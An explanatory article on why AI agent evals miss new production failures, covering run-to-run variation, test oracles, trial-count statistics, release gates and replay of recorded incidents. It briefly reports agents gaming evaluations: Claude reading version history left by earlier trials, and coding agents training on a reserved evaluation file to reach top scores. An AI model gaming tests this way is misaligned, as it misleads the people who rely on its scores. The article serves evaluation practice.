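# Why agent evaluations miss new failures in production, and how they differ from regression testing

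## What regression tests assume and where AI agents differ

Regression testing means rerunning a program's tests after each change to catch regressions, which are behaviours that worked before the change and no longer do. Most software companies automate this, with a server that runs all the tests whenever a programmer submits new code. Teams that build AI agents have copied the practice. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. Its tests are called evaluations, or evals, and each consists of a task, one or more attempts at it, and rules for grading them. Agents that pass their evals still fail with real users in production, often in ways nobody had written an eval for. Part of the reason is what regression tests assume, which is easiest to see in a very small program.

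### A ten-line function and its tests

Suppose a shop works out refunds like this:

```python
def refund_due(order, today, policy):
    if order.status != "delivered":
        return 0
    if order.refunded:
        return 0
    if (today - order.delivered_on).days > policy.window_days:
        return 0
    if order.damaged:
        return order.price
    return order.price - policy.restocking_fee
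```

A unit test runs one piece of code by itself and compares the result with an expected value. A programmer might give a refund function an undamaged $80 order delivered ten days ago, with a 30-day refund window and a $5 restocking fee, and check that it returns 75. She would also test an order delivered 30 days ago, which should still be refunded, and one delivered 31 days ago, which should get no refund.

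An integration test runs several pieces together. For example, the function reads the order from a database and passes the amount to a payment service, and the test checks that the right sum went out. Two pieces can each pass their unit tests and still fail together, for instance when the function returns 75 dollars and the payment service treats the number as cents. Any of these tests becomes a regression test once the team reruns it after later changes. If somebody changes `>` to `>=`, the day-30 test fails before a customer loses money.

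In software testing, a test oracle is whatever determines whether an observed result is correct. In the unit test, the oracle is the check that the result equals 75. A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same code. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) takes this definition from the older literature. The integration test above would be flaky if the payment company's test server timed out on busy mornings.

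A passing regression test shows only that this version gives the expected results for the tested inputs in the test environment. Programmers infer more than that, and with conventional code this usually causes no problems. They assume that the same input gives the same output, that they know the correct result in advance, and that parts that work alone also work together as specified. They also assume that they can keep the environment fixed during a test, and that a few examples can represent each class of input.

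### The refund agent

An agent could replace the function. Its harness, the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and history and carries out its tool calls, includes tools to look up an order, read the refund policy, issue a refund and send an email. A customer writes that her kettle came with a cracked lid, that she has thrown away the box, and that she wants her money back before Friday. The agent might look up the order, read the rule on damaged goods, refund the full price and send an apology. On another run, it might ask for a photograph first.

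Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund-support agent as its example, write one round of the loop as

S → Y → A → O → S′

The state S consists of the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the policy text, the available tools, the contents of the order database, and the current time. The model generates a text Y from the state, the harness turns Y into an action A, and the tool returns an observation O. All of these become part of the next state S′, so a difference at any point stays in the run and affects every later round.

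### Same input, same output

The most familiar source of variation is sampling. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each candidate token i the model computes a score z_i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A low temperature, T, concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature zero the software takes that token every time. The random draws come from a pseudo-random generator, so Hydari and Iqbal describe the output as a deterministic function of the generator's state, the model's weights, its full context, the decoding settings and the numerical environment. A team that rents its model from a provider controls only some of these.

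Even at temperature zero, the numerical environment can change a model's output. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch depends on the load from other users. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that computers round their sums, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and that graphics processors choose the order of addition according to batch size. The scores for each token can therefore differ in their last digits. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference determines which one the model outputs, and the two texts diverge from there. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as naming this changing load the primary reason nearly all hosted models give different answers to identical requests.

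Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured the effect on small models by running the same text alone and then in a batch of 32. In bfloat16, a common number format for deployed models, 320 of 32,640 token choices changed, just under 1%. If the changes were independent, an 80-token answer would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. In the study's test on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere, though many of those differences were probably only in wording. At full 32-bit precision, no token changed, but this took roughly twice the memory and computation.

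The best measurement of how much agents' results vary from run to run comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models, each in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, on 500 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, a collection of real software issues. They ran each combination ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in total. With nothing changed, the share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

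For example, the model Qwen3-32B worked twice on the same change to the web framework Django at temperature zero. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens, but at token 94 one continued with "search" and the other with "check". The first run searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports the largest variation on tasks that span several applications, where a run has more chances to diverge.

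Testing at temperature zero can also misrepresent an agent that will be deployed at a higher temperature. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a team that chose zero for repeatability would have tested a worse agent than the one it shipped. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no significant difference. Bjarnason and colleagues instead recommend running several trials per task, where a trial is one attempt by an agent at one task.

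### A correct answer known in advance

The kettle refund has one correct amount, but thousands of different emails would be fine. A check for the word "sorry" would reject some of them and accept many bad ones. Whether the agent should have asked for a photograph depends on the shop, and perhaps nobody there has decided.

Software researchers call the difficulty of deciding whether a result is right the oracle problem. In the position article *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) consider it especially acute for agents, because correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". Several different responses to one request can all be acceptable, and what is acceptable can depend on who is asking. A check has to accept all of these responses and still fail on a real fault. They add that many failures are visible only in the transcript, the full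 record of a run including messages, tool calls and tool results. If an agent refunds the right sum by luck, without reading the policy, a check of the final sum alone will pass it.

The oracle is also software, and it can be wrong. Chen found such an error when using τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. To find the correct final state, the benchmark's grading function resets the database, runs a reference solution in it, and does not restore the old contents. Chen's own test software read the database afterwards, so it graded the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Rescoring 4,320 runs lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first. The benchmark's own runner avoids the fault, which arose only in combination with Chen's software.

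Ordinary regression tests have a similar weakness. Tools such as EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests by recording what the code currently returns. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that this assumes the code is already correct. The refund function above has a bug that makes it return -2 for an undamaged $3 item and a $5 fee, which would charge the customer $2. A generated test would record -2 as the expected answer, then fail once somebody fixed the bug.

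### Parts that fit together

Even if each of the refund agent's tools has its own unit tests and the model has excellent scores, we still know little about how the model and the harness will work together, because no specification limits the model's output to what the harness can handle.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) examines 3,037 actively discussed issue reports from four agent projects. Of these, 255 (8.4%) describe failures that occur only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. In one report on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the harness had condensed a long history into a short summary that left out the edits already made, so the model drew up a new plan as if it had just started. In 108 of the 255 cases the failure was silent, with a fluent result and no error message. The true proportion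 could well be higher than 8.4%, because the sample includes only issues that users reported and discussed, and silent failures are the kind users are most likely to overlook.

In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) test a replay tool on six small incidents they built. In one, the refund amount equaled the order number. Software that pays whatever amount it receives can pass all its own tests and still issue that refund. The fix was to cap the amount.

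### Frozen surroundings

The refund function receives the date and the policy as arguments, so a test can hold both fixed. An agent looks up this kind of information itself, in databases and web pages that change. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed does not keep a web page unchanged or prevent a time-out. The customer's next message also depends on what the agent has just written, so evals for conversational agents often use a second language model to play the customer, and that model's messages vary too.

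The model's provider may also replace the model or change the software that serves it, and the agent then behaves differently even though the shop's own code has not changed. The service is not perfectly constant even between updates. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports rare divergences among thousands of completions from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, and mentions that identical open models perform differently from one provider to the next.

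A team can freeze much of this with some effort. It can pin a model version where the provider allows it, restore the database before every trial, or answer the agent's tool calls from a recording of an earlier run. The recording helps only as long as the agent makes the same calls as before. A careless reset can also leave information from one trial available to the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how its Claude model gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by previous trials.

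### Examples that stand for a class

Testers divide the refund function's possible orders into classes that the program should treat alike, then try one or two orders from each class and those at the boundaries, rather than every possible order. With code, they can justify the classes by reading the function's ten lines, where an order on day 12 takes the same path as one on day 13.

Nobody can read the model in this way. Its response may depend on the customer's spelling, her tone, the order of her sentences, or the length of the conversation so far. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as spacing, letter case or the order of examples, shifted performance substantially. If the agent passes the cracked kettle test, that is some evidence that it would handle the same complaint with typing errors and an angry remark about the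 courier, but nobody can say in general how much. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted measure of when a test suite for an agent is sufficient. Conventional measures count which lines or branches of code the tests have run, and these counts do not capture an agent's choices of tools and steps. Practitioners rely on judgement and leave gaps. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7 to 8% of tests cover security, performance, resilience and similar concerns.

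### Differences of degree and of kind

Traditional software is less predictable than Huo and colleagues assume. They start from the premise that it gives the same output for the same input, but programs with several threads produce results that depend on timing, and programs that call other companies' services break when those services change. Traditional software can also lack an oracle. A climate simulation, for example, has no table of right answers. Testers long ago developed metamorphic testing for such cases, which checks relations between results instead of the results themselves (a damaged item should never earn a smaller refund than an intact one). Traditional software also has bugs that only customers find, such as the negative refund, which occurred in ten lines of code that most reviewers would approve.

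Ordinary software, then, also has variation between runs, missing oracles, faults where components meet and unstable environments, but agents have them to a much greater degree. A team can usually find the cause of a flaky test in ordinary software, whereas some of an agent's variation is intended.

Agents seem to differ in kind from the function in two ways. First, nobody can find the classes of input by reading the model, as a programmer can by reading the function's branches. This is true of every system that learns its behaviour from data. Second, the function's possible actions are all in its code. It can return a wrong amount, but it cannot write to the customer, promise a replacement, or refund a different order. An agent's tools limit each step, but the model determines the order and combination of steps and the text of every message during the run, and no document lists the possibilities.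 A security hole can also let a program do things its authors never wrote, but only if an attacker forces it off its written path. An agent can take an unplanned course without an attacker, and that ability is sometimes the reason for using one.

### The parts of an agent eval

Evals are an attempt to test such a system anyway. Anthropic's guide names their parts, which apply to the refund agent as follows.

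| Part | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A single test with defined inputs and criteria for success | A cracked lid reported on day 12; success means one full refund and a clear reply |
| Trial | One attempt at the task | One complete conversation |
| Grader | The code, model or person that scores a trial | Code that checks the refund record; a second model that rates the email |
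| Transcript | The full record of the trial | Every message, tool call and tool result |
| Outcome | The final state of the surroundings | Whether the refund exists, whatever the email told the customer |
| Suite | A collection of tasks | Fifty complaints about damage, delay and missing parcels |

One task can have several graders. In one of the guide's examples, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution and kept to the policy, while code confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Other checks require the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. The guide warns against requiring tool calls in a fixed order, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

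Anthropic separates two uses of such a suite. A capability eval measures what the agent can do, and it should begin with tasks the agent often fails so that it can measure progress. A regression eval checks that the agent still handles the tasks it used to handle, and its pass rate should be close to 100%. Tasks can move from the first use to the second. Suppose the refund agent has to refund one item from a three-item order, and at first succeeds in three trials out of ten. Once better prompts and a newer model make it succeed almost always, the task no longer measures progress and "graduates" into the regression suite, which the team runs continuously to catch any decline.

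Tasks that have graduated into a regression suite can miss new failures because somebody thought of each one and the agent has already learned to do it. Anthropic also advises new teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. This is sensible, but it again fills the suite with problems the team has already seen.

### A better solution marked as a failure

The guide gives an example from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, of a solution the grader did not allow for. A customer wanted to change a flight booked in basic economy, and the airline's policy forbade changes to such bookings. To pass, the agent had to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy did allow passengers to change cabin class, and that flights booked in other cabins could be changed. It combined the two rules, and the eval recorded a failure. Anthropic considered the model's solution better for the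 user.

The outcome was certainly better for the user, but it is doubtful that the airline would agree. Anthropic's system card for the model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*, adds that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated more explicitly that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. The agent was therefore recorded as failing because the policy did not make its purpose clear and the grader accepted only one outcome. For a shop, the reverse error is more worrying. A grader that checks only whether a refund exists will also pass an agent that found an equally inventive route to a refund it should have denied.

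### What a pass means

A passing regression eval shows that the tested combination of model, harness and tools satisfied the eval's graders at least as often as the team's threshold requires, on the eval's tasks and from their starting states.

An agent that passes its test suite can still fail in production, because customers bring tasks the suite doesn't include and production has starting states it doesn't cover, including longer conversations. The graders check only some properties and may be wrong about those. The suite can also miss rare failures. If the agent pays out wrongly in one conversation in a thousand, a suite of 50 tasks with three trials each has about an 86% chance of containing no such conversation, while a shop with 10,000 conversations a day will have around ten. Anthropic lists false confidence as a drawback of automated evals when they don't match real usage.

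### Three kinds of miss

When an agent passes its evals and then fails in production, it helps to ask what the team had anticipated and what it had tested. The categories below are for convenience and are not standard terminology.

An untested risk is a failure that people had thought of but had no release test for. For example, people at the shop might agree that the agent could give in to customers who threaten a bad review, but never write a task to test for it.

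When a fault goes undetected, the tests covered what failed, but the failure was too rare or too small to show up, or it needed conditions that the tests lacked. For example, a test suite might include late returns, all of which the agent refuses. In production, the agent refunds one after forty messages of argument, but no test conversation ran past ten messages.

An unforeseen failure is one that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the agent correctly finds that the kettle is past its refund window, notices that the customer bought a toaster last week at the same price, and refunds the toaster instead. The amount is right, the refund record exists, and the customer is satisfied. No grader checks whether the refunded order matches the one in the complaint, because nobody realized they could differ.

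A new failure mode is a way of failing that no task or grader in the current suite was written to detect. It can be an untested risk, which someone anticipated but nobody wrote a test for, or an unforeseen failure, which nobody anticipated. An undetected fault is one the suite missed even though it had a test aimed at it. An untested risk needs a test, while an undetected fault needs more trials, finer measurement or more realistic conditions. Neither remedy helps against an unforeseen failure, for which a team needs a way to discover what it has not imagined. Untested risks and unforeseen failures can be hard to tell apart from outside a company, because the difference may depend on whether one employee once raised the matter internally.

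## Measuring whether an agent has got worse

*AgentAssay*, a paper and software tool by Bhardwaj from March 2026, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that sends support tickets to the right department 93% of the time, but only 71% of the time after a change to its prompt. A test that runs each version once on one ticket has a 71% chance of passing the worse version and a 7% chance of failing the better one. Bhardwaj therefore treats a regression as a statistically significant drop in the success rate.

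### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The tool runs the agent many times on one task and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is at or above the team's threshold, fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive otherwise.

With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive verdict, because the interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. The verdict is also inconclusive for 90 successes in 100 trials. With 180 in 200, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, so the agent passes.

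To compare two versions, the tool calculates the probability of seeing a drop at least as large as the observed one if the new version were no worse. The new version fails only if this probability is below 5% and the observed drop is at least δ, a minimum size that the team chooses. It passes only if the probability is 5% or higher and the test had enough trials to have a set chance, such as 90%, of detecting a drop of δ. Without the last condition, the easiest way to pass would be to run very few trials.

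Bhardwaj claims that, with enough trials, the rule catches a true drop of δ with the chosen probability. This can't be right, because if the true drop is exactly δ, the observed drop will be smaller than δ about half the time, and the rule doesn't allow a fail in any of those cases. A team that cares about drops of ten points should therefore set δ well below ten.

### Stopping early

The tool needs fewer trials mainly because it uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test keeps a running score and stops once the evidence is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of trials beforehand.

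Suppose a team wants to know whether its agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. The score starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69. The agent passes if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), about −2.25, and fails if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05), about 2.89. The agent therefore passes if its first 20 runs all succeed, and fails if its first five all fail.

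For these settings, Bhardwaj gives an average of 52 trials when the agent is fine and 34 when it has got worse, compared with 109 for a fixed-size test. His formulas give about 54 in both cases. That still saves around half the trials, but the larger saving he reports for an agent that has got worse seems to be an arithmetic error.

The tool also reduces testing costs in other ways. It reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how long its output was, and tests whether the average fingerprint has changed. It can use a short calibration to set the number of trials, run a cheaper model as a partial substitute, or start from the results of an earlier test. It can also reuse recorded runs for some checks, such as whether the agent kept to its rules, at no extra cost. A comparison can use recordings of the old version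 as its baseline, but it needs new runs of the new version.

### What the experiments tested

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials at a total cost of $227, testing GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4 in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code). Bhardwaj used 5,250 of the trials to describe how the models behave, with 50 trials for each combination of seven set-ups, five models and three scenarios. Another experiment compared five testing methods on ten model-scenario pairs, with 25 repetitions each.

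| Method | Average new trials per check | Average cost | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | $0.287 | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | $0.064 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | $0.059 | 86% |
| The same, with calibrated number of trials | 20.3 | $0.058 | 86% |
| Full system, reusing recordings | 0 | $0 | 94% |

The pass/fail methods have zeros in the last column because the agents succeeded in every trial of this experiment, so there was no drop in success rate to detect. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials every time for the same reason, since it always stops at the same point when every trial succeeds. The 78% saving was therefore measured only on agents that never failed.

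What the fingerprints detected is less clear. Bhardwaj says they detected subtle changes in behaviour, but he describes no deliberate change to the agents, and experiments with induced regressions were still in preparation. The method flagged 86% of comparisons in which the agent still did its job perfectly, so it could be very sensitive or it could be raising false alarms. The paper also gives this figure as 79% in another place. The trials were short, too. Four of the five models averaged between 106 and 142 tokens per trial, about a paragraph of text, whereas real agents often work for dozens of steps.

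Bhardwaj, a solution architect at the consultancy Accenture, did this work independently and publishes the software under his own label, Qualixar. No one else seems to have published a reproduction. The statistics he builds on are old and sound, and a team can use them without accepting his fingerprint results.

### How many trials a drop needs

The number of trials depends mostly on how small a drop the team wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and each trial is independent, the usual approximation for the number of trials per version is

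n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The squared sum is about 7.85. For the ticket agent,

n = 7.85 × (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.22² = 7.85 × 0.2710 / 0.0484 ≈ 44

For an agent that falls only to 90%,

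n = 7.85 × (0.93 × 0.07 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.03² = 7.85 × 0.1551 / 0.0009 ≈ 1,350

| Success rate falls from 93% to | Trials needed per version |
|---|---|
| 71% | 44 |
| 83% | 162 |
| 88% | 536 |
| 90% | about 1,350 |
| 92% | about 10,900 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks because changes to a young agent tend to have large effects, which can be detected with small samples. A drop of three percentage points in a mature agent takes a larger sample to detect, yet it would give a shop with 10,000 conversations a day 300 more bad ones every day.

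Small comparisons are unreliable because the same agent's results vary from run to run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, September 2026) tested coding agents on improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. It ran three agents with two models each, 52 times per pairing under the same settings, and scored each resulting program on a million flights the agents had never seen. The standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was typically 0.0107 on the paper's accuracy measure, which is larger than the 0.0095 difference between the averages of the best and worst pairings.

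Comparing two agents on the same model with three runs of each put the weaker agent ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling apart the best and worst agents on one model would have taken about 66 runs of each. Even switching to a larger model, which clearly helped on average, looked like a mistake 28% of the time when each model was run only once.

### Comparing on the same tasks

The formula above assumes that the two versions' scores are independent. A team can measure the difference between them more precisely by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Hard tasks lower both scores, so the effect of task difficulty largely cancels out.

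In a paired design with one trial per version on each task, only the tasks on which the versions disagree carry any information about which is better. If they disagree on a share d of the tasks and their success rates differ by δ, the number of tasks needed is approximately

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

In the earlier example of a drop from 93% to 90%, the two versions will disagree on 15.6% of tasks if their failures are unrelated. The formula then gives the same 1,350 tasks, so pairing doesn't reduce the number needed. But if both versions mostly fail on the same hard tasks and disagree on only 5%, about 430 tasks are enough. In that case, the new version fails 4% of tasks that the old one passed and passes 1% that the old one failed.

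An agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compares a plain agent with one that receives feedback from a simulated user. The feedback begins only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should match. Yet at temperature zero, the first attempts had different pass/fail results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With another model, they differed on 104 of 820. A new version will therefore get different results from the old one on many tasks even if nothing has changed, which limits how much pairing helps when each task is run only once. Running each task several times averages out some of this noise.

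Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of their 500 tasks per agent, or 4,500 trials, given the typical variation they measured. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs. If every trial used a new task and the success rate were near 34%, the formula for independent trials would require about 9,000 trials to detect two points, so keeping the tasks fixed roughly halves the number of trials. The result then applies to those 500 tasks and may not hold for others.

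### At least once, or every time

An average success rate is also a poor description of what a user experiences. Evaluators use two further measures, and Anthropic explains both in its guide. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task,

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

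Pass@k suits a tool whose user can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer might with code that has tests. Pass^k is the better measure for the refund agent, because each customer gets one conversation and cannot choose the best of three.

The gap between the two is large in practice. *ORAgentBench* (2026), which sets agents planning and scheduling problems, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code harness three times with the same setup. The agent solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once but only 14 all three times. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), a MiniMax model in the OpenCode harness attempted a set of SWE-bench tasks four times, and the best of the four runs scored 19.4 points above their mean. Scores on a single task can vary even more. On an expense claim in *SaaS-Bench*, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

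A suite's overall pass^k also cannot be calculated from its average success rate. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If every task had that same chance of being solved, the agent would solve only 0.5% of them five times in a row. It solved 15.5%, because it solves some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

This can make an unstable agent look stable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one configuration in which the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of the 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. A team that tracks only the overall score would miss that half its tests give inconsistent results.

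Some benchmarks now require repeated trials. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of agents working at a command line, accepts only results with at least five trials per task. Five trials are better than one, but still too few to settle a difference of about a point on a suite of a few hundred tasks.

### False alarms at the release gate

Many teams put their regression suite in front of releases as a gate, which blocks a new version if it fails. With ordinary tests, the natural rule is that everything must pass. Now suppose that an agent has 50 regression tasks and passes each one 99% of the time, which would be excellent. The chance that it passes all 50 in one run is

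0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The gate will therefore block about 40% of releases even if the agent has not changed. If each task is run three times and all 150 trials must succeed, the same agent passes only 22% of the time. Developers who see this many false alarms soon learn to rerun the suite until it passes, so the gate no longer protects against regressions.

Tolerating a few failures reduces false alarms, but the total number of failures is the wrong measure when the damage is confined to one task. If the gate allows two failures out of 50, it blocks an unchanged agent only 1.4% of the time. But if a change breaks one task completely and the other 49 each still pass 99% of the time, the gate lets that version through about 91% of the time.

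A better rule is to rerun the tasks that failed and block the release only if one fails again. An unchanged agent then has about a 0.5% chance of being blocked, while a completely broken task always blocks the release. However, a task whose success rate has fallen from 99% to 50% fails twice in a row only a quarter of the time, so it makes sense to rerun a failed task ten or twenty times instead of once.

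Bhardwaj handles the problem by testing each task statistically and correcting for the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, the strongest evidence must meet a significance level of 0.05/50, or 0.1%, to count. At that level, detecting the drop from 93% to 71% on a single task takes about 96 trials per version instead of 44, or 4,800 per version across the suite. A person reviews any inconclusive result, which seems sensible if this doesn't happen every day.

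### When no trial fails

A team may run a thousand trials, see no failures at all and conclude that the agent is safe. The rule of three gives a quick check on that conclusion. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still compatible with a clean result at the 95% level is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. For the refund agent's 150 trials, three on each of 50 tasks, the limit is 2%.

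A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, such as a refund sent to the wrong person, has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of appearing at least once in 1,000 trials. In a million sessions with real users, it would occur about 100 times on average. The team would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release. The same calculation helps determine how long a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets the release first, should last.

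Even these figures are optimistic, because they are valid only if the trials are independent draws from the situations the agent will meet in production, and a thousand trials of 50 tasks are not.

### More trials or different tasks

Teams often add trials when an eval is unreliable or when a failure reaches production undetected. More trials of the same tasks reduce the noise in the measured success rate, which makes the eval more reliable and helps catch some faults it would otherwise miss. Only different tasks widen the range of situations the suite covers.

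Suppose a team wants to estimate the refund agent's success rate over all the complaints customers might send. The average is 80%, and the rate for individual complaints varies around it with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One trial on each of 50 randomly chosen complaints gives an estimate with a standard error of 5.7 points. Twenty trials on each of the 50 reduce this to 3.0 points, and more repeats on the same complaints cannot bring it below 2.8. Using the same 1,000 trials on 1,000 different randomly chosen complaints reduces it to 1.3.

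These numbers depend on the tasks being a random sample of real complaints, and most suites are far from random. Neither running the existing suite a million times nor adding more tasks of the same kind would reveal the toaster mix-up if no task gave the agent a second purchase to refund.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found something similar when they tested programs written by their agents on flights from 2007. They had already measured the programs' gains over the original code precisely on 2006 flights, running each pairing 52 times and scoring each run on a million flights. On the 2007 flights, the programs kept only about a third of those gains.

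An evaluation also misses failures that its graders don't check for. In the same study, ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A team that looked only at the score would have picked one of these runs as its best result, and running more trials would have produced more such runs. The researchers caught them because they had also written checks for how each program used its data.

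## Replaying a recorded failure as an exact test

Measuring an agent takes many trials because the model's output varies. But a team can record a failed run and replay the model's output to test the code around the model, which takes only one run and gives the same result every time. Programmers already do this with ordinary software. *Good to Go* (2026) mentions the rr debugger, which replays a program's execution, and "cassettes" of recorded web traffic, which tests play back instead of contacting a real server. Huo and colleagues say agent developers still lack replay that is deterministic enough for regression testing. Chawla and Koul of Microsoft built a replay tool, Chronicle, to try to provide it.

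### From an incident to a test

Chronicle records a run at its boundaries, the points where a rerun could turn out differently. These are calls to the model, calls to tools, and routing decisions about which step comes next. A programmer marks each boundary with one line of code. Whenever a run crosses a boundary, Chronicle removes any secrets and saves the input, the output and details such as the model version. It labels each crossing with the boundary's name and a count, so the first call to the model is `agent[1]` and the next is `agent[2]`.

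Suppose the cracked kettle cost $80, its order number was 4821, and the model confused the order number with the amount, as in one of Chawla and Koul's incidents. The recording contains three crossings:

1. `agent[1]`: the model requests a refund of $4,821.
2. `issue_refund[1]`: the tool pays $4,821.
3. `agent[2]`: the model writes to the customer that $4,821 is on its way.

In a full replay, Chronicle returns the recorded output at all three boundaries and runs only the ordinary code between them. This reproduces the incident without calling the model or paying anyone, but it can't test a fix to the refund tool, because the tool never runs.

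Cut-point replay lets the programmer choose which crossings run live with new code. To test the repaired tool, she takes `agent[1]` from the record and runs `issue_refund[1]` live, connected to a test version of the payment service. The tool receives the exact request that caused the failure in production, and the test checks that the tool does not pay the refund. The test fails with the old tool and passes with the repaired one.

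The team then stores the recording and the check with its code. Its continuous integration server will repeat the incident after every code change.

### What six incidents can establish

Chawla and Koul evaluated Chronicle on six incidents, each with a small agent that calls a model, then a tool, then the model again. Five of the incidents are the refund, an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to the wrong account and the deletion of a production file. In the sixth, the request is to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the tool sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000.

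In all six cases, the cut-point test failed on the faulty code, passed on the repaired code and passed after a harmless edit. When Chawla and Koul replayed every crossing from the record, including the tool, the test failed on all three versions because it never ran the changed code. Twenty full replays gave identical results. Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of a 0.3-second model call.

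This shows little more than that the mechanism works. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, the repairs and the checks together, and they acknowledge that the results don't measure how well the method detects faults in general. They also replaced the model with a simulation that always gives the same answer, so the replays were unlikely to differ. None of the runs contains a loop or a retry, which help make real failures hard to reproduce. Even if the six incidents were a random sample of real ones, six successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%, since 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05.

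Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and the tests caught 51 of them. Another 31 altered only details that the checks are designed to ignore, such as a status label. The remaining 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. None of the uncaught changes let the recorded unsafe action through.

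The refund incident shows that a test with only one input can pass even when the repair is incomplete. The repair is a flat $500 cap on refunds, which blocks the recorded refund of $4,821, so the test passes. But if the kettle's order number had been 312, the same confusion between order number and amount would have led the agent to refund $312 for an $80 kettle, which the cap allows.

### When a fix makes the record out of date

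The repaired tool also changes what should happen next.

| Crossing | Recorded run | Replay with the repaired tool |
|---|---|---|
| `agent[1]` | Requests $4,821 | Requests $4,821 (from the record) |
| `issue_refund[1]` | Pays $4,821 | Refuses (live) |
| `agent[2]` | Promises the customer $4,821 | No longer known |

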